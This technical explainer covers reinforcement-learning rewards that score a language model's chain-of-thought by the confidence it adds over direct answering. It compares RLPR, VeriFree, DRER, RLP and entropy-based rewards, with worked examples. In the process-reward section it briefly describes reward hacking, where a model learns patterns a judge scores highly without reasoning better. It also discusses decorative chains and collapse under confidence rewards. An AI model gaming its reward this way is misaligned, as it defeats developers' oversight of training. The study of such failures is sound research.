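# Rewarding chain-of-thought by how much it raises a language model's confidence over direct answering

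## Outcome rewards and what they leave unscored

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train large language models to write out their reasoning before they answer a question. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning before it. Since 2025, several research groups have tried rewarding the reasoning as well, in proportion to how much it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer.

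### The probability of an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. The same machinery can also score a text that somebody else wrote: feed the text in, read off the probability of each token given everything before it, and multiply. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, the probability of a whole text is the product

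P(x₁ … x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁).

Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 in turn. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.36.

Such products shrink fast. A hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each multiply to about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and somewhat longer texts fall below the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can hold. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithms of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, measured in nats, are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, and they add up to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36. Log-probabilities are never positive, and values nearer zero mean more confidence. A difference between two of them corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so a rise of 0.69 nats is a doubling, whether from 0.4 to 0.8 or from 0.0001 to 0.0002. These two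 improvements count as equal, although only the first makes much difference to what the model will output.

A chain-of-thought, or chain, is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Researchers first obtained chains by showing the model a few worked examples or adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A chain consists of ordinary tokens, and the probability of each answer token depends on them because they come earlier in the text. Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. To answer correctly without a chain, the model has to assign high probability to 77 from the question alone. After a chain that lists the eight primes and ends with "58 + 19 = 77", the model can almost copy the answer. A chain that contains a mistake can lower the probability of 77.

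### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. For each question, the model writes several responses, each with its own chain of thought and final answer. Random token sampling makes the responses differ. A checker compares each final answer with the reference answer in the training data and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the checker runs the code on test cases instead. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of higher-scoring responses more probable and those of lower-scoring responses less probable.

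This loop has worked well at scale. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question. The model was rewarded only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags, and the company supplied no human reasoning to imitate at this stage. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems in mathematics, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method's main limitation is the range of subjects it can cover. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLPR* that rule-based checkers take laborious engineering for each new domain, and they consider it impossible to devise such rules for free-form answers in ordinary language.

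A response's effect on the model depends on its advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below a comparison value. The update multiplies the advantage by the direction in parameter space that makes the response's tokens more probable, so a positive advantage raises their probability and a negative one lowers it. Subtracting a comparison value that does not depend on the response makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second neural network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the comparison value. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs less compute because it instead compares each response with others to the same question. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

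Of four responses to the question about primes, only A is correct. B stops before adding 19, C counts 1 as a prime, and D counts 9 as one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Response | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| B | 58 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.33 |
| C | 78 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.33 |
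| D | 86 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

The last column shows REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each response with the mean of the *other* responses and does not divide by the standard deviation. Lambert shows that its advantages are the differences from the group mean multiplied by a constant, here 4/3. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, enlarges the advantages in lopsided groups. A single right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 in a group of four and 3.87 in a group of sixteen. Lambert calls this a bias, but adds that rare successes on hard questions may be just what a model should learn from.

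If all four responses are right, the mean reward is 1, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all four are wrong, because the mean is then 0. Such a group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, whatever its chains contain. These groups are common in practice. With sixteen responses per question, a question that the model solves 2% of the time produces sixteen wrong answers in about 72% of groups, and one that it solves 95% of the time produces sixteen right answers in about 44%. Many developers therefore discard questions before training unless the starting model solves them in between 20% and 80% of attempts. Within that range, fewer than 3% of groups of sixteen are all right or all wrong.

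The problem returns as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, reports that the share of questions whose sampled answers were all right kept growing during training. DAPO makes four main changes to GRPO. It lets a token's probability rise further in one update, weights every token equally rather than every response, penalises overlong responses, and keeps sampling until each batch contains only groups with both right and wrong answers. Adding this last change raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain over a plain GRPO baseline of 30%. The changes were added one after another, so the filter might give a different gain on its own.

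### Two complaints about the outcome-only reward

Filtering saves effort but discards every question on which all the attempts fail, even if one chain came much closer than another. This is one reason for the complaint that an outcome-only reward is sparse, meaning that it provides little information for the amount of text the model writes. Another is that GRPO and RLOO give every token in a response the same advantage. In the table, D's chain may contain eight correctly identified primes, one false one and a series of correct additions, yet every token receives −0.58. *FIPO* (2026), a later modification of GRPO, starts from this uniform credit, which ignores how much each step contributed to the outcome. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to 65,536, with a single judgement of correctness for each response.

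Sparse rewards mostly make training less efficient. Over enough samples, tokens that tend to lead to right answers receive more positive than negative updates, but the number of samples needed is large because rewards of 0 or 1 give noisy estimates.

The other complaint is that outcome rewards measure only whether the final answer is correct, which more samples do not change. If response B instead listed 9 among the primes, never corrected the sum, and still gave 77, two of the four answers would be right, and GRPO would assign an advantage of exactly 1 to both the sound chain and the muddled one. He, Rong and colleagues (2025) make this their central objection in *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*. They argue that a reward for final answers cannot separate reasoning that raises the likelihood of the correct answer from "decorative"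 chains that merely accompany it.

If a chain of thought has no influence on the answer, it precedes right and wrong answers at the same rate as any other chain without influence. Its advantage is therefore zero on average, and training neither strengthens nor removes it. When the answer does depend on the chain, an outcome-only reward already favours helpful chains, because they lead to right answers more often. Leaving the chain unscored is therefore a bigger problem for questions the model could answer directly, and for chains that reach a right answer by a faulty route, than for problems the model cannot solve without working them out. How far trained models leave their reasoning unused has to be measured, because it cannot be worked out from the advantages alone.

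### Scoring the reasoning itself

The established remedy is a process reward, which scores the reasoning as well as the result. It is usually denser than an outcome reward, with a score after every step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built the best-known example at OpenAI, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Human labellers marked each step of 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels. The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, a second language model that predicts whether each step is correct. They then used it to choose the best of many candidate solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers alone. The two models had different training data, but process supervision also did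 better in a smaller experiment that held the data fixed. Neither experiment used the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. *DeepSeekMath* did, with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and step-level rewards again did better than a single reward at the end on both benchmarks tried.

However, having experts label every step becomes prohibitively expensive at scale, as *ScalePRM* (2025) notes. Several methods avoid human labellers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one, Math-Shepherd, which labels a step automatically by estimating how likely it is to lead to the correct final answer. These methods still require training and running a second model to judge the steps, and the model being trained can learn to produce patterns that the judge scores highly without reasoning any better. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) lists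 this reward hacking among the key obstacles. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models make rewards gameable again, a problem that checkable answers had removed. DeepSeek declined to use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because of reward hacking and because retraining them takes substantial computing power.

Yu et al. and He et al. instead take the score from the model being trained. They measure its confidence in the reference answer with and without the chain of thought, and reward the difference. This requires only a reference answer and a second measurement of the model's confidence in it, not step labels or a separate judge.

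## How a model's confidence in an answer is measured

Rewarding a chain of thought for the confidence it produces requires choosing which answer to score and how to combine the probabilities of that answer's tokens into one number. RLPR, the method of Yu and colleagues, scores the reference answer. So does VeriFree, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed at about the same time in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. Other methods score the model's own answer and use no reference answer.

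### Scoring an answer the model did not write

After its chain, the model normally writes its own answer, which may differ from the reference answer. The training program replaces the model's answer with the reference, then runs the question, chain and reference through the model to get the probability of each reference token. This takes a single run of the model (a forward pass) because the program already has every token, whereas generating text takes one run per token. In *GeneralThinker* (2026), the model puts its answer in a box, and the program keeps everything before the box and replaces the box's contents with the reference.

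A tokeniser may merge the last character of the tag that opens the answer with whatever follows it, so the same text can break into different tokens before and after the swap. Zhou and colleagues therefore end the chain just before the tag's closing bracket, because no token in a standard vocabulary spans that point. Training became unstable when they split the text after the full tag instead.

In the earlier example about primes, response C's chain arrives at 78, so the reference answer, 77, will probably get a low score after it, even if most of its additions are correct. When the reference answer is short, scoring it this way is often nearly the same as checking whether the chain's last line matches it.

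### Four ways to combine the token probabilities

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, set out the main candidate measures in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. The table applies them to an example from Yu and colleagues, in which a three-token reference answer has slightly different probabilities after two chains of thought.

| Score | Formula for n tokens | After chain 1: 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | After chain 2: 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 |
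|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability (VeriFree) | p₁ × … × pₙ | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Log-probability | log p₁ + … + log pₙ | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Log-probability per token | (log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n | −1.69 | −1.15 |

The sequence probability is five times as high after the second chain, while the mean token probability rises by only 2.5%. The log-probability rises by ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and the per-token log-probability rises by a third of that. Yu and colleagues use the example to argue for the mean, saying that the sequence probability is too sensitive to small variations such as synonyms.

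The example doesn't quite fit group-relative training, where only the differences within a group count. If the chains differ only in the probability of the first token, the product and the mean are both linear functions of that probability, so GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, assigns identical advantages under either. The advantages differ when several tokens vary, because one improbable token leaves almost no credit for the others under the product. The token probabilities (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.01, 0.2, 0.3) have products of 0.0063 and 0.0006, which are practically equal beside a chain that scores 0.5, but their means are 0.54 and 0.17.

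A long answer is more likely to contain an improbable token, and the product of its token probabilities is tiny even without one. If every token has probability 0.9, the sequence probability is 0.48 for seven tokens but 0.00003 for a hundred. All chains then get a reward of almost exactly zero, which leaves RLOO with almost no differences to learn from. GRPO would enlarge the differences by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but the products typically differ by large factors, so the best chain in the group would get nearly all the credit. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by training only on reference answers of fewer than seven tokens.

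The log-probability falls only in proportion to length, to −10.5 for the hundred tokens above. Developers also maximise it when they first train a model to predict text. However, it has no lower limit, so a single very bad chain can dominate a group. For example, a chain that lowers the probability of the reference answer from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the log-probability by 4.6 nats. Kwiatkowski and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it discourages a model from being confidently wrong. Suppose two chains give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, and two others give it 0.3 each. Training on probability favours the riskier first pair, which has the higher average probability (0.45 against 0.30), while training on log-probability favours the second, which has the higher average log-probability (−1.20 against −3.51).

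Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length has no effect within a GRPO group, because all the chains in the group share one reference answer and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the length. Without that cancellation, dividing by length gives questions with long answers less weight.

The mean token probability does not shrink toward zero on long answers either, but it is not the probability of any event, and predictable tokens can dominate it. Suppose nine tokens of a ten-token answer have probability 0.99 whatever the chain contains. A chain that gives the one decisive token a probability of 0.01 still scores 0.89, compared with 0.99 for a chain that gives it 0.99.

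All four scores depend on the exact wording of the reference answer. If the reference is "physician" and a sound chain leads the model towards "doctor", the first token of the reference gets a low probability. The product of the token probabilities falls by the same factor. Their mean loses at most one token's share, provided that the later tokens are easy to predict once "physician" is in place, so the problem is smaller but remains. Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters in mathematics, where 8/5 and 1.6 are the same answer. They collected equivalent correct answers to the training questions, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without them, and found that the additional wordings helped only slightly. Prose answers have many more equivalent forms, though, so the effect there could be much larger. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) instead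 scores how probable the reference answer is after the model has given its own. An equivalent answer should make the reference likely even if the wording differs.

### Sequence probability as an expected reward

For all its fragility, the product has a property that the other scores lack. Suppose that after some chain the model answers "77" with probability 0.3, and that only this exact string counts as right. Outcome-only training samples one answer and pays 1 in 30% of cases and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.3. VeriFree pays 0.3 every time. With x for the question, z for the chain, y for the sampled answer and y* for the reference,

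E[1(y = y*)] = Σ_y P(y | x, z) · 1(y = y*) = P(y* | x, z),

where 1(y = y*) equals 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The two rewards therefore have the same expected value for every chain, and training on either pursues the same objective.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that VeriFree's update is no noisier than the ordinary one. Its update for a given chain equals the average of the ordinary updates over all the answers that could follow that chain. By the law of total variance,

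Var(ordinary update) = E[variance due to the sampled answer, given the chain] + Var(VeriFree update),

and the first term on the right cannot be negative. Statisticians call the trick Rao-Blackwellisation: replace a random quantity by its known average and one source of noise disappears. How much disappears depends on the chain. Given the chain, a 0-or-1 reward has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 0.3 but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. A chain that ends by stating its answer leaves little to chance afterwards, so the saving is greatest where the chain leaves the answer open. The noise from sampling the chains themselves remains in every case.

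The equality holds only if exactly one string is correct. If several are correct, VeriFree's reward is the expected score under exact string matching, which gives no credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference.

Unlike an ordinary reward, VeriFree's reward depends on the model's own parameters, so its update has two parts. One makes high-scoring chains more probable. The other makes the reference answer more probable after the chain, as in ordinary supervised training. This second part is weighted by the sequence probability, so bad chains contribute little to it. If the reward were the log-probability, the weight would always be 1. Zhou and colleagues object that a chain ending in "a total of 7 apples" would then still train the model to give the reference answer, 6, which could teach it to ignore its reasoning. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.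 RLPR's update has no second part. It applies the reward to the response as the model wrote it, including the model's own answer.

### How well the scores separate right from wrong

Yu and colleagues directly tested whether their score ranks correct responses above incorrect ones. They sampled eight responses to each prompt in a mathematical and a general collection, and human annotators judged which were correct. From each collection, they kept 50 prompts that had both correct and incorrect responses. They measured the ranking by AUC, the probability that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

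The rule-based checker scored 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on general prompts. A language model trained as a verifier scored 0.92 on mathematics and 0.69 on general prompts. Yu and colleagues report that mean token probability beat the trained verifier by at least 2% on mathematics and 20% on general prompts, which means scores of about 0.94 and 0.89 if these are percentage points. Even a model with only half a billion parameters produced scores that beat the trained verifier in both domains.

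For a yes-or-no checker, an AUC of 0.61 means that it accepts right responses only 22 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to correct answers that the rules failed to recognise. That is consistent with a survey of errors in automatic rewards, *Checking the Checkers*, in which Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite evidence that rule-based checkers recognise, on average, 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but 35% to 58% in general science. Still, part of the probability score's advantage comes from the use of AUC, which rewards a graded score for ranking responses that a yes-or-no checker leaves tied. The sample is also small, at fifty prompts per domain.

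The choice of confidence score affected training results far more than anything else Yu and colleagues varied. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 41.4% on TheoremQA, a set of science questions that call for theorems, and 37.6% on the mathematical benchmark Minerva. RLPR, which uses mean token probability, raised these results to 55.4% and 56.5%. Using sequence likelihood instead lowered them to 33.5% and 34.2%. Leaving out the subtraction of the direct-answer score lowered RLPR's results by less than three points on each benchmark.

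This is evidence against using the product for answers of unrestricted length more than against the product in general. VeriFree, with its short answers, reached 47.6% and 49.0% when Yu and colleagues ran it on the same starting model, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues later found little difference between the two scores on short mathematical answers. It is also not entirely clear which formula the ablation used, because Yu and colleagues include an n-th root in their formula for sequence likelihood but describe the plain product when they discuss the ablation. With the root, the two chains in their example would differ by a factor of 1.7 instead of 5.

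Even the mean may work less well for long chains. RLPR limited responses to 3,072 tokens. In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how the probability of the reference answer changes as chains grow, using two sets of hard exam questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. As chains got longer, the scores of those ending in right and wrong answers moved closer together, and scores varied less within each group. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding of almost no correlation between score and response length (−0.06 on average), because the average score can stay the same while the score becomes worse at distinguishing good chains from bad.

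Kao and colleagues add a proof that long chains of similar length tend to receive similar scores. The proof assumes most of what is in dispute, that the part of the difference specific to each chain vanishes as length grows, so the claim depends mainly on the measurements. If the measurements hold generally, they are a problem for GRPO, which divides small differences in score by a small standard deviation and so turns them into full-sized advantages. RLPR discards groups whose scores vary little, but only after using compute to generate them.

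### Confidence in the model's own answer

A confidence reward that needs no reference answer could train a model on questions that nobody has answered. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed one, called RENT, in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. It rewards low entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

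The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is lower when the model is more confident. It is 0.69 nats when two tokens each have probability 0.5, 0.06 when their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0 when one token is certain. RENT's reward is the negative of the average entropy over the response. A similar method, Intuitor, uses a reward called self-certainty, which measures how far each distribution is from one in which all tokens are equally likely.

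This confidence is related to correctness, at least in mathematics. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the mean probability of the tokens in each solution's final answer to try to pick the one correct solution out of ten. Without extra training, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B picked correctly 27% of the time, compared with 13% when it graded the solutions in writing and 10% for guessing. Training on RENT's reward raised the same model's accuracy from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024. Formatting explains a little of the improvement, since a reward for the correct answer format alone raised accuracy to 77.4% and 15.6%, respectively. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and on both benchmarks the researchers trained the model on the test questions, though without the answers.

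The weakness of this reward is that it does not depend on whether the answer is correct. If the model is as confident in 78 after response C as it is in 77 after response A, both responses earn the same reward, whereas a score based on the reference answer would give C almost nothing. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, entropy minimisation is informative only if the model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the questions concerned.

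He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens otherwise in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They begin with a related reward that pays 1 for agreeing with the majority of the model's sampled answers. Let p be the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The optimum for that reward is then a model that gives this answer with probability

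p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β at 1, repeated rounds would raise a probability of 0.40 to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Real training moves only part of this distance each round, but it still moves toward certainty in whichever answer was most common at the start. He, Zuo and colleagues extend the analysis to entropy and self-certainty, and conclude that all these rewards sharpen preferences the model already has.

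Their experiments mostly support this. They trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer that was already most likely, whether right or wrong. Training on a large set of problems helped at first but later did harm, and it collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. The reward formulas explain some of these failures. Multiplying the probabilities of the model's own tokens favours short responses, and averaging entropy favours repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. However, sharpening sometimes helped on new problems. Training on problems the model mostly got wrong still corrected its answers to two it had not seen.

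Other papers report similar problems. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), rewarding certainty shortened responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps, while responses under ordinary GRPO were about 5,300 tokens long. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked entropy at the tokens it classes as critical. By the end of training, the model was more confident at these tokens in its wrong responses than in its right ones, so a reward for confidence would favour the errors.

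A model can also state its confidence in words, for example by writing "80%" after its answer. This number is generated text and need not match the token probabilities. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train models to state a confidence q and reward them with c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer receives −0.81 if the stated confidence is 90%, and −0.01 if it is 10%. If the true chance of being right is p, stating q = p gives the highest average reward, p². This rises with p, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

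After this training, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.03 on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For a model trained only on correctness, the gap between token probabilities and accuracy was 0.36. Damani and colleagues explain that such a model usually commits to an answer during its chain of thought, which inflates the probability of the answer tokens that follow. Those probabilities still ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than the stated confidences did, with an AUC of 0.72 against 0.69. Group-relative training uses only differences between responses, so inflated probabilities matter less for a reward than for a person deciding whether to trust an answer.

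## The gain over answering directly

A high probability for the reference answer does not show that the chain helped, because the model might have been just as confident without it. Three methods therefore subtract the score that the same answer gets with no chain. RLPR does this for questions with known answers, as does DRER (Dynamic Reasoning Efficiency Reward), which He and colleagues propose to discourage decorative chains. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to ordinary text.

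Suppose the reference answer is a single token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.20 when answering directly. Chain A quadruples this probability to 0.80, chain B halves it to 0.10, and chain C raises it by a quarter, to 0.25. The gains in log-probability are 1.386, −0.693 and 0.223 nats, respectively.

### Three formulas

DRER starts from the log-probability per token. Let a be the reference answer, with n tokens a₁ to aₙ, and let z be the chain. DRER uses two prompts for the same question: x_r asks for reasoning and x_d asks only for the answer. The margin between the two scores is

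Δ = (1/n) Σₜ [log P(aₜ | x_r, z, a₁…aₜ₋₁) − log P(aₜ | x_d, a₁…aₜ₋₁)],

and the full reward is

R = R_task + λ tanh(Δ), with λ = 1.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, keeps the sign of the margin and squeezes its size into the range from −1 to 1. He and colleagues chose it for numerical stability and to cap extreme values, so that one very bad chain cannot dominate a group. However, it also maps large gains to nearly the same value. For a one-token answer that becomes k times as likely, tanh(Δ) equals (k² − 1)/(k² + 1), which is 0.98 for a tenfold rise and 0.9998 for a hundredfold one. Gains of this size are common. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, chains that turned a wrong answer into a right one raised the log-probability by an average of 2.46 nats per token, and the tanh of 2.46 is 0.99.

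The task reward R_task gives 2 points for a right answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for one the program cannot read, plus or minus 1 for the format. With the right format, a right answer earns at least 2 even with the lowest possible confidence gain, and a wrong answer earns at most 0.5. Among well-formatted responses, the confidence gain can therefore affect only the ranking within right answers and within wrong answers. DRER's second component, which does not use confidence, shrinks the advantage of any response that is unusually long or short compared with recent correct ones. A response only eight tokens outside the normal range loses 63% of its advantage.

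RLPR subtracts probabilities instead of logarithms. Let m(z) be the mean probability of the reference tokens after chain z, and m₀ their mean probability without a chain. The reward is

r(z) = clip(m(z) − m₀, 0, 1),

where the clip function replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The upper limit never comes into play, since two averages between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. The lower limit matters a great deal: chain B, which halves the model's confidence, receives the same reward as a chain that changes nothing.

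Yu and colleagues call the subtraction "debiasing". They treat the score after a chain as the sum of a contribution from the reasoning and a contribution from everything else, including the question and the wording of the reference answer. Scoring the answer without the chain isolates the second contribution, and subtracting it leaves the first. This works only if the two contributions are additive, and a probability cannot rise above 1. If direct answering already gives 0.90, the highest possible reward is 0.10 under RLPR, or 0.105 nats as a log gain. The reward therefore still depends on the question after the subtraction, but easy questions now get little reward, whereas before they scored high whatever the chain contained.

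RLP (Reinforcement Learning Pre-training) applies the comparison during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary documents. The program cuts a document off at some point, and the model writes a chain about what might come next. In one of Hatamizadeh and colleagues' examples, a news story about a school ornament competition breaks off after "The four winning classes will", and the chain suggests that the next words may say what the winners receive. The reward depends on the single token that actually follows. With s for the text so far and w for that token,

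r(z) = log P_θ(w | s, z) − log P_φ(w | s).

Here θ stands for the current parameters of the model, and φ for those of a second copy that does no reasoning. After every training step, the program moves the copy slightly toward the current model:

φ ← 0.999 φ + 0.001 θ.

The formula applies at any position in any text, but generating a separate chain for each position would take far too much compute. The experiments used one randomly chosen token per document, usually with sixteen chains of up to 2,048 tokens each. The update changes only the probabilities of the chain's tokens, and there is no separate reward for a correct answer.

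| | Chain A | Chain B | Chain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer (0.20 directly) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Log gain, in nats (RLP) | 1.386 | −0.693 | 0.223 |
| tanh of the log gain (DRER, without the task reward) | 0.88 | −0.60 | 0.22 |
| Clipped difference (RLPR) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.05 |

All three formulas rank the chains in the same order, but the relative sizes of the rewards differ. Chain A's reward is twelve times chain C's under RLPR, six times under RLP and four times under DRER. The formulas differ more when the model initially gives the correct answer a low probability. If a chain raises that probability from 0.0001 to 0.0004, RLP and DRER give the same reward as for chain A, while RLPR gives only 0.0003.

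### The expected reward as a reduction in cross-entropy

Ordinary text rarely has a single correct continuation, so a chain may earn a high reward on one document by luck. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove what the reward measures on average. Their result uses cross-entropy, the quantity that developers minimise in pretraining. If q(w) is the true probability that token w comes next, and a model predicts P(w), the cross-entropy is

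CE(q, P) = −Σ q(w) log P(w), summed over every token w.

It is lowest when P equals q. Now fix the text s and the chain z, and average the reward over the tokens that might follow:

E[r(z)] = Σ q(w) [log P_θ(w | s, z) − log P_φ(w | s)]
= CE(q, P_φ(· | s)) − CE(q, P_θ(· | s, z)).

The proof splits the sum into two parts, each of which is a negative cross-entropy. The expected reward is therefore how much lower the cross-entropy is for predictions made with the chain than for the copy's predictions without it.

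Suppose a weather report continues with "rain" 70% of the time and "snow" 30% of the time, and the model gives each word a probability of 0.5 without a chain. A chain that leads it to the correct 0.7 and 0.3 gets a reward of 0.336 nats when the next word is "rain" and −0.511 when it is "snow", for an average of 0.082. A chain that raises the probability of "rain" to 0.95 gets a larger reward when the next word is "rain" (0.642) but −2.303 when it is "snow", for an average of −0.242. Overconfidence therefore lowers the average reward, unlike under the rewards for confidence in the model's own answer.

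Hatamizadeh and colleagues also show that averaging this identity over all positions in a document gives the document's reduction in cross-entropy per token. A randomly chosen position therefore gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of that reduction. The proposition adds very little for a mathematics problem whose reference answer is the only acceptable text, because q then puts all its weight on that answer and the identity reduces to the definition of the reward.

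A second proposition concerns the average over chains. Suppose the model wrote a great many chains for the same text and averaged the predictions that followed them. The averaged prediction would be

M(w | s) = Σ_z P_θ(z | s) P_θ(w | s, z).

The logarithm is a concave function, meaning that its curve bends downward, so the average of several logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. This is Jensen's inequality. Applied to the chains, it gives

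E_z[log P_θ(w | s, z)] ≤ log M(w | s),

and subtracting log P_φ(w | s) from both sides gives

E_z[r(z)] ≤ log [M(w | s) / P_φ(w | s)].

If the model writes chains A, B and C equally often, the average reward is 0.305 nats. Averaging the predictions from the three chains gives the answer a probability of 0.383, which is 0.651 nats better than 0.20. The average reward therefore understates the gain from pooling the chains, and training that raises the average reward also raises the guaranteed minimum for that gain.

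The two sides are equal when every chain leads to the same probability. This can happen because every chain is equally good or, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues acknowledge, because the chains have no effect on that probability. A tight bound therefore doesn't show that the reasoning is useful.

### Whether the gain is information

Hatamizadeh and colleagues call their reward "information gain". The nearest standard quantity is pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were independent. For a chain z and an answer a to a question x, it is

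For a question x, the gain from a chain of thought z is the log-probability the model gives the answer a after z, minus the log-probability it gives a when answering directly. This difference is the pointwise mutual information between z and a, given x: PMI(z; a) = log [P(z, a | x) / (P(z | x) P(a | x))] = log P(a | x, z) − log P(a | x).

The right-hand side looks exactly like a log gain. However, P(a | x) in this definition is not free to be any direct-answer score. The rules of probability require it to be the average over the model's own chains:

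P(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) P(a | x, z).

In the example, this average is 0.383 rather than 0.20. The pointwise mutual information is 0.736 nats for chain A, −1.344 for chain B and −0.427 for chain C. Chain C's value changes from positive to negative because the chain is better than answering directly but worse than the model's usual chain.

The probability a model gives an answer under a separate direct prompt need not equal the average over its chains of thought. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that the two are different in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, a later paper from the VeriFree team. They are easy to confuse because the usual notation is similar for both. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the probability of the answer given the question to mean the average over chains, while in DRER and RLP much the same expression refers to a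 model that writes no chain.

The average gain over many chains can show which of the two a program has computed. By Jensen's inequality, the pointwise mutual information with a fixed reference answer, averaged over the model's own chains, is never positive. In the example it is −0.345 nats. Tang and colleagues show that the size of this shortfall is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the chains the model writes and the same chains reweighted by how likely each makes the reference answer. If the average gain is clearly above zero, the direct-answer score must be lower than the model's own average, and the gain is not pointwise mutual information.

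The log gain and the pointwise mutual information differ by the same amount for every chain on a given question, here 0.651 nats, so they rank the chains in the same order. The log gain measures the benefit of reasoning over answering directly, while the pointwise mutual information measures the benefit of writing this chain instead of another. If every chain raised the probability from 0.20 to 0.80, each would have a log gain of 1.386 nats and a pointwise mutual information of zero. The log gain is therefore more relevant to a claim that reasoning helps. DRER and RLPR are further from information in the technical sense, because DRER divides by the length of the answer and applies tanh, and RLPR does not use logarithms.

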